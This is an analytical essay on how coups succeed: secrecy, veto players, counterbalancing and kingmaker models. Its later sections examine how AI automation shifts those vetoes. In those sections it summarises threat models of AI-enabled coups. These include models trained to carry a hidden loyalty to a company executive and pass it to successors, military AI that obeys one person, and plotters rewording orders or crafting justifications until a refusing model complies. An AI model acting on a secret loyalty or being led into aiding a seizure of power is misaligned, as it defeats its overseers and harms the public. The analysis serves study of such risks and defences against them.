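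The independence assumption can exaggerate this effect. Leaks often have a common cause, such as an informer in the regiment or a phone that the security service has tapped. Suppose each plotter's chance of leaking still averages 2 percent, but is 0.5 percent in nine plots out of ten and 15.5 percent in the tenth, which the security service has penetrated. A plot of 50 now stays secret 70 percent of the time and a plot of 5 about 92 percent, so shrinking the plot still helps, but much less than it did under independence.

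The formula also assumes that every recruit is equally likely to leak. But organisers approach their most trusted friends first, so the fiftieth recruit is probably riskier than the fifth. If the first five each have a 1 percent chance of leaking and the other 45 each have a 3 percent chance, the plot of 50 has only a 24 percent chance of staying secret.

Recruits also consider what the others will do. Qi notes that defecting to the incumbent is often safer than plotting and brings a more predictable reward. A recruit who learns that 49 others know the secret may expect one of them to talk, and decide to inform the government first. The leak probability then rises with the size of the plot, and deciding whether to keep quiet becomes a coordination game itself.

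The risk of a leak also grows with time. If each person has a 2 percent chance of leaking the plot per month, 5 people who wait ten months run the same risk as 50 people who wait one. A small group can therefore wait longer for better odds of success. A technology that replaced recruits could raise the success rate as well as the number of attempts.

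## Counting the people whose consent a seizure needs

Five plotters can't hold a capital against its garrison, even if they keep their plan secret. They need other people to stand aside, including the garrison, the palace guards, the police and the judges who could declare the new government unlawful. Veto-player models count these people and estimate how likely each is to let the seizure go ahead.

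The term "veto player" comes from the study of lawful policymaking. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement a policy decision requires. Some are institutions, such as the president, House and Senate in the United States, and others are parties in a coalition government. Policy is harder to change when there are more veto players, when they disagree more, and when each is more united internally. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, counts many in Italy and the United States but only one each in Greece and the United Kingdom, where policy can therefore change more abruptly.

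In veto-player theory, if the veto players in a presidential system can't agree on how to solve the country's problems, a military regime may replace the system. A second chamber of parliament could therefore make a coup more likely by making deadlock more likely, although a second army might make one harder to carry out.

Scholars of coups write more often about counterweights, kingmakers or winning coalitions than about veto players. Calling anyone who could stop a coup a veto player extends the term beyond lawful policymaking, and some of Tsebelis's assumptions don't hold for coups.

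Constitutions don't list the veto players in a coup, so a forecaster has to work out who could stop one in practice. In Ghana in 1967, for example, loyal mid-level officers stopped a coup by arresting the plotters, though no organisation chart would have shown that they had a veto.

A coup can also succeed even if everyone with the power to stop it would rather have kept the old government. A senator who prefers the existing law can defeat a bill by voting against it. A garrison commander who prefers the existing government may still keep the troops in barracks, because the alternative to accepting the coup is a battle, not simply the status quo.

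Plotters can also remove a veto player by force, for example by arresting a commander, and a leader who expects trouble can dismiss one. But an arrested commander's unit or colleagues may still resist. When plotters in Turkey held the chief of the general staff captive in 2016, other senior commanders denounced them on television.

### Who has to act and who can stand aside

Suppose a capital has three army brigades and a presidential guard. Plotters can take power with any two of the brigades if the guard stands aside. A minimal winning coalition is a set of actors that can seize power but could not if any member left. This capital has three, each made up of the guard and a different pair of brigades. The guard is a veto player because it belongs to all three. No single brigade is a veto player, because the plotters can succeed with the other two.

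If each of the four bodies has an independent 80 percent chance of going along with the coup, the plotters get the guard and at least two brigades about 72 percent of the time. A forecaster who treated all four as veto players would put the figure at 41 percent. Counting every armed body as a veto player therefore overstates a government's safety.

The table lists some bodies whose consent plotters often need. Which of them really have a veto varies from country to country.

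| Body | What the plotters need from it | When a refusal hurts most |
|---|---|---|
| Capital garrison | Some units seize key buildings, and the rest stay in barracks | First hours |
| Presidential guard | Lets the plotters reach the leader | First hours |
| Air force | Doesn't attack the plotters or fly in loyal troops | First hours and days |
| Broadcasters | Transmit the plotters' announcement and not the government's | First hours |
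| Police | Don't resist, and later keep order for the new rulers | First days and weeks |
| Courts | Don't declare the new government unlawful | Weeks and months |
| Finance ministry | Keeps paying soldiers and officials | Weeks and months |

Only a few of these bodies have to act for the plotters on the first night. The people who act usually have to know the plan in advance, so each of them might leak it. A police chief who only has to stay at home can learn of the coup from the radio. Plotters can therefore keep the plot small even when they need many people to acquiesce.

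The courts and the finance ministry may matter too late to affect how researchers classify the coup. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days, even if they run out of money in the second month.

In a self-coup, the leader already controls the palace and the treasury, but may need soldiers to close a parliament or arrest its members. If those soldiers stand aside, the parliament keeps sitting. Some of the South Korean troops sent to the National Assembly in December 2024 stalled, which helped the lawmakers. The same inaction by a palace guard during an ordinary coup would help the plotters.

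### Multiplying the chances

Suppose that a coup needs the acquiescence of *n* veto players, and that player *i* acquiesces with probability *a*ᵢ. If the players choose independently, the coup succeeds with probability

Pr(success given an attempt) = *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₙ.

If eight players each acquiesce independently with probability 0.8, the chance that all of them do is 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent. That chance rises to 43 percent if each probability is 0.9 and falls to 6 percent if each is 0.7.

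The same formula can include the plotters' ability to remove people. If they have probability *f* of neutralising a player who refuses, that player fails to stop them with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)*f*. With *a* at 0.8 and *f* at 0.5, this is 0.9, so the plotters' overall chance rises from 17 to 43 percent.

But the players may not choose independently. If all eight follow the same cue, such as a broadcast claiming that the coup has won, they all acquiesce or all refuse. The coup then succeeds 80 percent of the time, although each player's chance of acquiescing is unchanged.

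Reality probably lies somewhere between the two cases. Let λ be the probability that the players move as one, and suppose that they otherwise choose independently. If they all have the same *a*, the chance of success is

λ*a* + (1 − λ)*a*ⁿ.

An even mixture, with λ at one half, gives 48 percent for eight players.

| Veto players, each with *a* = 0.8 | Independent | Even mixture | Move as one |
|---|---|---|---|
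| 4 | 41% | 60% | 80% |
| 8 | 17% | 48% | 80% |
| 20 | 1% | 41% | 80% |

In the even mixture, adding players cannot bring the seizure's chance of success below 40 percent, because half of the time they all follow the same cue. A forecaster who only counts veto players will conclude that twenty protect a government far better than eight. But in a coordination game, the extra twelve may add almost nothing, because each player is trying to guess what the others will do. Extra veto players protect a regime only if their choices do not all follow the same expectation.

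A player who can stop a coup alone has less reason to guess what others will do. Suppose the officers of a presidential guard would lose 2 units if they stood aside and the coup succeeded, because they expect the plotters to disband the guard. Fighting would lose them 1 unit if the coup failed and 5 if it succeeded. If the guard can defeat the coup by itself, it fights, whatever it expects others to do. If it also needs the police to fight, it resists only when it is more than 75 percent sure that they will.

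Whether a commander refuses to join a coup depends partly on whether they believe one refusal would be enough to stop it. Plotters who announce that resistance is futile are trying to weaken that belief. If they persuade a guard unit that it can't stop them, its veto doesn't help the government, even if the unit could have stopped them.

### Dividing the armed forces

Rulers who counterbalance the army with other armed forces are trying to create players who will reliably veto a coup. Counterbalancing is the best-studied form of coup-proofing, and it offers a rough test of whether adding players helps against coups.

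Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, analysed 151 states between 1962 and 2008. The statistical model estimates the chance of an attempt, then the chance that it succeeds, allowing for the fact that only some countries had an attempt. Powell measured rival forces in several ways because simply counting them can mislead. Togo and Kenya each had one paramilitary force able to fight on the ground. Togo's had 750 members, less than a tenth of the army's size, while Kenya's was a quarter of the army's size and, by one description, could have crushed the army alone.

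On all of Powell's measures, coups were less likely to succeed where rival forces were stronger or more numerous.

| Measure | Chance of success as the measure rises | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Index of the number and size of rival forces | Falls from 69% to 36% | 83 |
| Number of separate ground forces | Falls from 77% to 22% | 141 |
| Paramilitaries' share of armed personnel | Falls by about a third | 231 |

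If all of a country's forces always made the same choice, adding more of them would not change the success rate. The fall from 69 to 36 percent is about what three extra players would produce if each independently acquiesced with probability 0.8. This is only weak evidence against perfect coordination, because all three results are statistically significant only at the 10 percent level and Powell had few coups to work with. Rulers who divide their forces may also differ from other rulers in ways the model does not account for.

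Mobutu Sese Seko's rule in Zaire shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of counterbalancing. After seizing power in 1965, he first tried to build a professional army, but its commanders soon forced him to dismiss a prime minister they disliked. He then created so many separate guards, brigades and security services that by 1980 Zaire ranked above about 90 percent of the sample on two measures of counterbalancing. Anyone planning a coup would have needed the cooperation of several bodies built to prevent one, and Mobutu ruled for more than thirty years.

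But Mobutu also paid for loyalty, with spending per soldier rising from $1,280 in 1966 to $2,687 in 1975. In Powell's full sample, the yearly chance of a coup attempt falls from 3.3 percent when spending per soldier is low to 1.9 percent when it is high, and coups against higher-spending governments are also less likely to succeed. Once the model includes this spending, richer countries no longer have clearly fewer attempts. Baker and colleagues' estimate that income reduces the benefit of a coup may therefore partly reflect what richer governments can pay their soldiers.

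Rival forces, by contrast, had no clear effect on the number of coup attempts in Powell's data. De Bruin found the same, and also found that creating a new security force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021) describes the data behind the later book on the subject. The data cover 110 countries over fifty years and draw on more than 2,200 memoirs, government documents, news stories and other sources. They record who supervises each force, how it is equipped and where it is stationed, so De Bruin could identify the forces capable of opposing the army.

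De Bruin found that some soldiers had reason to resist because they feared a new government would disband or demote a force that had served the old one. A rival explanation is that commanders of separate forces rarely meet, so plotters can't easily sound them out in private. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, this second explanation was a much poorer fit for De Bruin's cases, twelve of which were failed coups.

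Adding a body that waits to see who wins may do little to protect a ruler, because it will follow the same cue as the army. A body that expects the plotters to abolish it has a lower *a* in the product formula and a reason to resist even when others are wavering. The number of commands is therefore a poor guide unless the forecaster also considers what each one would lose.

The type of force seems to matter as well. New popular militias and intelligence services raised the risk of an attempt in the next year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no significant effect. The case studies fit this only in part, because Ghana's ruler had trouble after creating a presidential guard. Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and avoided that trouble.

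De Bruin also acknowledges that the data can't rule out the opposite explanation, that new forces are a symptom of coup risk, as coup-proofing is in Baker and colleagues' estimates.

If plotters wait for acceptable odds, stronger defences should reduce attempts and leave the success rate steady. Powell and De Bruin found a lower success rate but no fewer attempts, which fits Baker and colleagues' attempt rule better. But officers who see money and status going to a rival force have less to lose from a failed coup, so they may accept worse odds. Resentment could then cancel out deterrence, so that plotters try as often but fail more.

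A ruler who wants to divide the army has to do it before the army retaliates. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) builds on research that treats timing as essential and examines how dictators manage this, focusing on failed coups. The period after a failed coup is plausibly a good time, since the boldest plotters are in prison or exile and the other officers have just learned that the regime is fairly strong. If rulers do act then, some of the protection that researchers attribute to new forces may come from the failed coup that preceded them.

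A refusal sometimes starts a war instead of ending the coup, which the product formula also leaves out. De Bruin found that coup attempts are more likely to escalate into civil war where an armed counterweight exists. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963 and a coup in 1965 that became a civil war. A forecast therefore needs civil war as a third outcome, besides success and failure. De Bruin's evidence comes from traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States, so it is weak evidence about the veto players in a self-coup.

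### Supporters who can also strike

A body that could stop a coup can also attempt one. The simple veto count misses this because it treats every additional body as an obstacle. Kenya's air force appears in most lists of bodies that could stop a coup, since aircraft can attack rebel columns. In 1982, after President Daniel arap Moi had filled the military with members of his own ethnic group, the air force attempted a coup and failed.

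In Gallego and Pitchik's model (*An Economic Theory of Leadership Turnover*, 2003), a coup is more likely when the dictator has more powerful supporters. The dictator depends on *n* "kingmakers", whom Gallego and Pitchik picture as exporters. In each period, everyone sees the export price, and the dictator decides how much to spend on services that raise the exporters' profits. One randomly chosen kingmaker then decides whether the kingmakers stage a coup, which always removes the dictator.

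After a coup, one of the kingmakers becomes dictator with probability *g*. Otherwise an outsider takes over, and each kingmaker loses his position with probability *h*. A coup also wipes out that period's profits. Kingmakers therefore stage a coup when they expect to gain more under a new ruler, including the chance of becoming that ruler, than from their current profits and their future under the old ruler.

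The dictator can prevent a coup by keeping the kingmakers' profits high enough. Let *V* be the average value of becoming dictator, and let δ be the weight that people give to the next period relative to the present one. The total profit that the kingmakers must receive is

*g*δ(1 − δ)*V* / (1 − *r*δ), where *r* = 1 − *g*/*n* − (1 − *g*)*h*.

Here *r* is the chance that a given kingmaker is still a kingmaker after a coup. Having more kingmakers reduces each one's share of the profits and chance of taking the throne in the same proportion, so these effects cancel out. But a kingmaker who is less likely to take the throne this time is more likely to remain a kingmaker and get another chance later. This raises *r*, so the dictator has to provide more.

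If *g* and *h* are both one half and δ is 0.9, a dictator with two kingmakers has to provide profits worth about 8 percent of *V* in each period. With ten kingmakers, the figure is about 12 percent if *V* stays the same. When the export price is low, providing that much costs more than staying in power is worth, so the dictator spends nothing and loses power.

Gallego and Pitchik also offer a reason why long-serving rulers face fewer coups. More talented dictators can buy off the kingmakers even when export prices are lower, so the less talented fall first and the survivors are increasingly talented. The kingmakers learn something about the dictator from a bad year without a coup, whereas officers in Little's model learn how strong the regime is from a failed coup. Once a forecaster knows the lowest export price a dictator has survived, years in office add no information.

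The evidence that more kingmakers mean more coups is indirect. Gallego and Pitchik cite a study of African countries, which found that leaders became more likely to lose power unconstitutionally as their ethnic group's weight rose beyond a certain point. They reasonably interpret a larger group as a larger pool of possible replacements, but the study did not count kingmakers.

The kingmaker model and the product formula give opposite answers because they assign different powers to the same people. A kingmaker can start a coup that nobody can stop, whereas a veto player can only block one. A real brigade may be able to start coups and block them. Suppose each of *n* armed bodies has a 1 percent chance per year of attempting a coup, and each of the others then acquiesces with probability 0.8. Ignoring years with more than one attempt, the yearly chance of a successful coup is as follows.

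| Armed bodies | The others choose independently | The others move as one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 8 | 1.7% | 6.4% |
| 13 | 0.9% | 10.4% |

If the bodies decide independently, dividing the army raises the risk until there are about five of them, and the ruler needs thirteen to be safer than with one. If the other bodies all act together, each new body only adds another possible source of coups. These figures assume that plotters don't become more cautious as their odds worsen, which is at least consistent with what Powell and De Bruin found about coup attempts. A ruler would do better with bodies that can block a coup but can't lead one, such as a unit that controls the armoury but has no tanks.

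### What supporters get from the ruler

So far the acquiescence probability, *a*, has stayed fixed while the number of players changed. Selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use to study how leaders respond to threats, suggests that the two are linked. The selectorate, *S*, is the set of people who could become essential supporters of the leader, who draws the winning coalition, *W*, from it. *W* only has to keep a ruler in power, whereas a minimal winning coalition in a coup has to be able to install a new one.

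Supporters are loyal partly because a new leader may replace them. If a challenger chose *W* supporters at random from a selectorate of *S* people, a current supporter's chance of keeping a place would be *W*/*S*. With 100 supporters in a selectorate of 10,000, this chance is 1 percent, so few supporters would risk a change of leader. With 100 in a selectorate of 500, it is 20 percent. Supporters in the larger selectorate should therefore be less willing to let a coup succeed, though both rulers depend on the same number of people.

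The size of the coalition also affects what its members receive. A leader with few supporters can reward them with private benefits, such as contracts and import licences, while keeping much of the revenue. A leader with many supporters has to spend more of the revenue, mostly on public goods that benefit everyone. Members of a mid-sized coalition do worst, because the private benefits are spread thinly and the leader still spends too little. They may welcome either a purge that spares them or an expansion that brings more public goods.

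Supporters value these benefits only if they expect the leader to last. Once something such as a mass protest, an illness or a rumoured coup makes them doubt that, they start looking for another patron. Supporters who have always been loyal may all waver in the same week, so a long record of separate, reliable institutions is weak evidence that their members will choose independently in a crisis.

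*Coups* (2025), a recent extension of the theory, applies it to coups. One condition it identifies as making them likely is a winning coalition close to the size at which members are worst off, which in this model is small or intermediate. As the coalition grows, the risk of a coup can therefore rise before it falls, whereas a forecaster who counted only veto players would expect the risk to fall steadily as their number rises.

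In *Three Roads to a Coup*, the political scientist Alastair Smith distinguishes three reasons insiders may attempt a coup. They may want to prevent a revolution, for example when mass protests threaten their privileges as well as the leader's. They may want to replace a leader who gives them too little. They may also act because the leader gives them unusually much. In Smith's global game, this generosity signals that the leader will soon try to shrink the coalition, so members attempt a coup before they are purged.

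Smith uses corruption to measure supporters' rewards and finds that coups are most likely when protest is high and growing, when rewards are too low, and when rewards are higher than economic and political conditions would predict. Corruption is a crude measure, since it also includes money that officials steal without the leader's approval. Even so, the result complicates Powell's finding that better-funded armies attempt fewer coups. High pay over many years may keep officers loyal, but they may take a sudden increase as a sign that the leader is preparing to get rid of some of them.

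## Who holds the veto when AI does the work

If a treasury official must approve the army's pay each month, that official could refuse to pay the new rulers' soldiers after a coup. The soldiers might not stay loyal for long without wages. If an AI system takes over the official's job, somebody can still stop the payments, and who that is depends on how the system works. A forecaster who just crosses the official off the list of veto players might therefore miss an obstacle that plotters still face.

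| How the AI system works | Who can now stop the payments |
|---|---|
| It carries out any order from an authorised user | Whoever gives the orders |
| It refuses orders that break rules written in advance | Whoever writes the rules or can change them |
| It appears to serve the treasury but secretly serves somebody else | The hidden principal |
| It works only while engineers or a supplier keep it running | Those engineers or that supplier |

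One system can fit several rows. A rented model might refuse most unlawful requests, obey a minister with special access, and stop working if its foreign supplier withdraws it.

### What governments have automated so far

On 23 April 2026, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take on half of the government's sectors, services and operations within two years. An AI agent carries out a series of actions without a person directing each one. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government will assess ministers on how well and how quickly they adopt the new methods.

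This is a target, and the work is at an early stage. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop in August, under the motto "Human leads, AI enables", to launch the project's strategic track. Even if the government meets the target, its automated share, α, may not be one half, because renewing licences matters much less in a coup than paying soldiers.

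Officials who must still approve what the agents do keep a formal veto. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, doubts that having a human "in the loop" is a sufficient safeguard. People who favour this safeguard usually have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disbelieved a computer's report of an American missile launch and did not pass it on. Petrov's veto worked because he doubted the machine. An official who approves hundreds of an agent's proposals a day, nearly all of them sensible, may stop checking for any that should be refused.

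Armed forces are starting to automate too. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, points to the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, in which one crewed aircraft directs a handful of autonomous drones. Pilots in place of the drones could have questioned an order, hesitated or refused. The one remaining pilot still can, and that pilot's refusal holds back the whole group, but plotters need to win over only that one person.

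### Systems that obey

An order to take an island passes down through officers who break it into smaller and smaller orders, until somebody steers a particular ship to a particular place. An army needs these officers to obey normally. But each can question an order, carry it out slowly or refuse it as plainly unlawful, so a criminal order from the top may get no further than the next officer.

Torges argues that AI systems could fill this chain one layer at a time. The next layer above the drones is a lead drone, or "mothership", which receives an objective, such as suppressing the air defences in one sector, and plans the individual attacks. Higher systems could then direct several motherships. In the extreme case, only the person at the top remains, and every unit follows that person's orders. The danger grows well before then, because each layer of automation leaves fewer people in control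 of a decisive share of the force.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a government could acquire an army that obeys one person, even though few would knowingly buy one. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to insist that military AI systems follow presidential orders. In one of their scenarios, a government under threat from a rival hurriedly buys robot soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but don't make clear which comes first, so in some situations the robots carry out unlawful orders.

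Robots that obey the president make an ordinary coup harder, because a rebellious colonel can't recruit them. They also make a self-coup easier, because they wouldn't stall as some of the soldiers sent to South Korea's National Assembly did in 2024. If the robots obey the chief of the general staff instead, the president is in danger and the chief is safe. A forecaster therefore has to know whom the robots obey before deciding whether automation raises or lowers the risk, and should forecast coups and self-coups separately.

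The systems also need a way to recognise the person they obey. Turkey's plotters gained little from kidnapping the chief of the general staff in 2016, because he refused to help them. If the army had been a fleet of drones that accepted any order carrying his authentication code, the plotters would have needed only the code. Hackers who obtained the code could also command the drones, without having to capture him.

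Torges proposes safeguards of the kind that nuclear states developed, since they too put overwhelming force in the hands of a few people:

- **Integrity of command** means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Cryptographic authentication is the main tool.
- **Containment** limits how much of the force any one point in the network can reach, and avoids a single vulnerability that all the systems share.
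- **Soundness of command** checks the orders themselves. Either more than one party has to agree before the force can act, or systems further down refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Commanders have good reason to adopt authentication and containment, because both protect their control from hackers and malfunctioning systems. They often resist soundness of command because it limits what they can do. Yet it is the only one of these safeguards that directly stops a self-coup, since a president who holds the genuine codes passes every authentication check. Davidson and colleagues recommend a related rule, that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. This rule would add a veto player to the chain of command, but it usually needs the consent of the person it restrains.

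### Systems that refuse

A system that refuses unlawful orders can restore some of the protection that human soldiers provided. It may do better than soldiers in one respect. If its rules take no account of who is winning, it is outside the coordination game, and plotters can't sway it by claiming that they have already won.

Officers can decide during a coup whether to obey an order, but whoever writes an AI system's rules has to decide in advance when it should obey. Davidson and colleagues ask what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal, or when it knows too little to judge. The South Korean troops who went to the National Assembly were acting under a martial law decree that lawmakers had not yet voted down. A system instructed to refuse unlawful orders would have had to judge whether the decree was lawful.

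A narrower rule, such as never preventing a legislature from meeting, is easier to apply. But unless it made an exception for emergencies, it would stop the army from clearing the building during a real bomb threat. Plotters would then exploit that exception by reporting a false threat. Davidson and colleagues expect that military leaders could use AI to help them write such justifications and tailor them to get past the systems' objections.

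A human army is likely to include someone who doesn't believe the justification for a coup, but an army of identical AI systems may not, because a justification that works on one copy will probably work on all of them. In the product formula, ten thousand copies may therefore count as little more than one veto player.

Refusal also protects a government only if the people seizing power need the system to act. If a president orders robots to close the parliament and they do nothing, the parliament stays open. But rebels marching on the palace will get in if the robots guarding it do nothing because they can't tell whose orders are lawful. The rules therefore have to specify when the robots must defend the government, and the robots have to be able to recognise that government.

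People who can change the rules after the system is in use can also hold a veto. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers put a ban on assisting coups into their model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave, and into their contracts with governments. They also want several independent groups to test whether the models comply. Such a ban is only as strong as the procedure for amending it. If one minister can order engineers to retrain the system overnight, that minister holds the veto even if the spec bans assisting coups.

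### How often would a model refuse?

To include a rule-bound system in the product formula, a forecaster needs the probability that it will acquiesce, which is one minus the rate at which it refuses to take part in a seizure of power. Testers can put the same question to a model thousands of times, which they can't do with a general, but the result applies only to the version they tested.

The US government's experience with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, shows why it matters who holds the veto. In 2025, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The Defense Department uses separate models called Claude Gov. Safeguards on the commercial version can intervene when they detect harmful activity, but the monitoring safeguard on Claude Gov only records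 a risk score, which Anthropic can't see. These details come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the government.

A refusal rate for the public version of a model would be a poor guide to what the military's version would do. The CDC episode also shows that a high refusal rate can be misleading, because a public health agency's prompts were presumably legitimate. A model that refuses everything alarming would score well on a test of only unlawful orders, but an army would soon replace it or loosen its rules.

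None of this provides a number good enough for a forecast. A useful measurement would test the model that the army actually runs, with the same instructions and tools, and would mix unlawful orders that look lawful with lawful ones that look suspicious. It would also account for repeated attempts. If a model refuses a given order 95 percent of the time, and its responses to different wordings are independent, a plotter who tries 20 wordings has a 64 percent chance of getting it to comply at least once. A plotter who kept putting the same proposal to a human officer would probably be arrested within a few attempts. Automatically reporting refused orders to a court or legislature would restore some of that risk.

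### A hidden principal

In the systems described so far, the people in charge know whose orders the AI follows. Davidson and colleagues also consider AI that appears to serve the army or the government but has a secret loyalty to someone else, and acts for that person when it matters. They think the head of an AI company is the most likely beneficiary.

In their account, the chief executive first replaces the company's engineers with AI systems that openly obey the company's leadership. The executive then tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive, and that generation does the same to its successors. Eventually the army buys and tests a descendant of these models, which passes because it behaves normally until the executive gives the order.

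A count of veto players in that army would be wrong. The general staff would appear to control the drones, and the generals would believe they did, but the real veto would belong to a person outside the chain of command. The plot would also need few human recruits, so it would have a good chance of staying secret.

When Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025, researchers could already train models to hide their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model also took so much technical work that somebody would probably have noticed. The engineers needed for this work were therefore veto players who could stop the scheme at the start, and the danger is that automating their jobs would remove that veto.

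Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that detection methods will also improve, but they worry that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to its training data and the inner workings of its models. Whether an auditor holds a real veto therefore depends on practical arrangements that an outsider can check, such as what access the contract gives and whether the army can reject a model that fails the audit.

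A secret loyalty has drawbacks for the plotter as well. The plotter can't use it to reassure human allies before the coup without telling them about it, and each person told might leak it. The plotter also can't easily rehearse, and may have to trust that the hidden instruction has survived every round of retraining, whereas a general can judge from years of daily contact whether a brigade will follow.

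### Engineers as a palace guard

Dictators have long had to choose between loyal subordinates and competent ones, since the generals who win wars are also the best placed to stage coups. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an article he wrote with the security technologist Bruce Schneier for *Foreign Affairs*. They argue that AI seems to offer rulers a way out of this choice, because they can use it to watch subordinates more closely or replace them.

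A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Although the bureaucrats it monitored had no formal power to block it, their pressure led local governments to begin abandoning it in 2019.

A ruler who replaces subordinates with AI comes to depend on the engineers who build, maintain and retrain it. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Rome's emperors and once auctioned off the empire. They influence which threats the system flags and what information the ruler receives, and the ruler can't evaluate their technical work. During a revolt, they could delay alerts by a few hours or make a recognition system fail. Gunitsky notes that the Praetorian Guard could replace Nero without killing him, by abandoning him for a rival.

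Rulers do seem to regard such people as hard to replace. When IT specialists began to leave Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government offered technology workers subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription, and exempted their firms from taxes. These concessions are good evidence that the workers have bargaining power but weaker evidence that they hold a veto, since a country at war has many reasons to keep its programmers, and the case in which engineers cut off a ruler's information during a revolt is so far hypothetical.

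If engineers have this power, they resemble Kenya's air force more than a court or a second chamber. They can obstruct a ruler's seizure of power, but they can also help a challenger, so they are possible plotters too. Because there are few of them, a conspiracy among them is also easier to hide.

Gunitsky disagrees with Davidson and colleagues mainly about whether AI systems will keep needing human engineers. He expects them to for the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent AI researcher who thinks full autonomy is close. If AI also takes over maintenance, the praetorians lose their leverage, and the veto returns to whoever gives the orders or to a hidden principal.

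### Vetoes from abroad

Most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI themselves and will have to rent it. The Emirates' plan relies on a platform called FedAI, and the companies that have joined it include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud (Faisal 2026, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*). OpenAI and Oracle will operate a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi. American companies subject to American law would therefore run some of these systems, which gives the US government a possible veto.

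In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off access to AI models. At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. To comply, the company disabled both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order was a letter requiring a licence for any export or transfer of the models, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls an unprecedented step. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

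Anthropic believed that the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Nobody was trying to stop a coup, so the episode shows only that a foreign government can make a model unavailable within hours. Even that power seems limited, because Anthropic's other models kept working, and a regime that could switch to one of them would have lost some capability but not its administration. A regime that runs a model on its own computers could lose updates and repairs but keep the model. Faisal describes FedAI as a sovereign platform inside secure government infrastructure, which suggests that the Emirates want some of this protection.

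Washington would also have to learn of a coup, decide to oppose it and issue an order, and by then the plotters might already hold the palace. A foreign veto, like a refusal by the courts or the finance ministry, is more likely to hurt the plotters in the following weeks.

Depending on outsiders is risky, but some rulers may welcome foreign control because outsiders have little hope of taking the throne themselves. Gunitsky points out that the Byzantine emperors employed the Varangian Guard, and that in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion to put down internal revolts. As long as their own government remains friendly, foreigners are close to the ideal guard in the kingmaker model, able to block a coup but not to lead one.

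### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested whether a supplier can veto what its own government does. Anthropic's contract terms barred the US military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, both of which could be useful in a seizure of power. From autumn 2025 the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

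On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that his department had many other vendors, and that they would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it didn't, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

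Courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August, the district court in California ruled that the response was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

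Anthropic could refuse to sign a contract, but it could not stop a military operation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's restrictions on the military's use of Claude were purely contractual. The company had no technical means of enforcing them, could not directly see how the military used Claude, and could not access the models once they were running in a national security system. If an official had used Claude to plan a self-coup, Anthropic might have learned about it from the news. Anthropic has also said that operational decisions are the military's to make, and that its exceptions concerned only broad areas of use.

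Anthropic's bargaining power depended on how easily the government could replace it. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that Claude was then the only AI model in use for the military's most sensitive work, and quoted a defence official who complained that the company was "that good". A supplier has no veto once the government has other suppliers that will accept the government's terms, just as no single brigade had a veto in the capital with three brigades.

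This complicates the advice of Davidson and colleagues that armies should buy AI systems from several providers. If each provider runs a different part of the force, one secretly loyal model can't control all of it, and any provider can disable part of it by refusing. But if the providers are interchangeable, the government can replace whichever one objects.

The phrase "all lawful uses" excludes a coup on paper, since a coup is illegal by definition. But the customer interprets the phrase, and a leader attempting a self-coup will usually claim to be acting within the law. A supplier that can't see how the customer uses its model won't know there is anything to dispute.

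### How hard it is to take over an army

Jake Steckler, a former US Army company commander, thinks many people in AI safety greatly underestimate how hard it is to seize military power. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) is about AI systems that rebel against human control, but much of its argument also applies to people who want to use AI in a coup.

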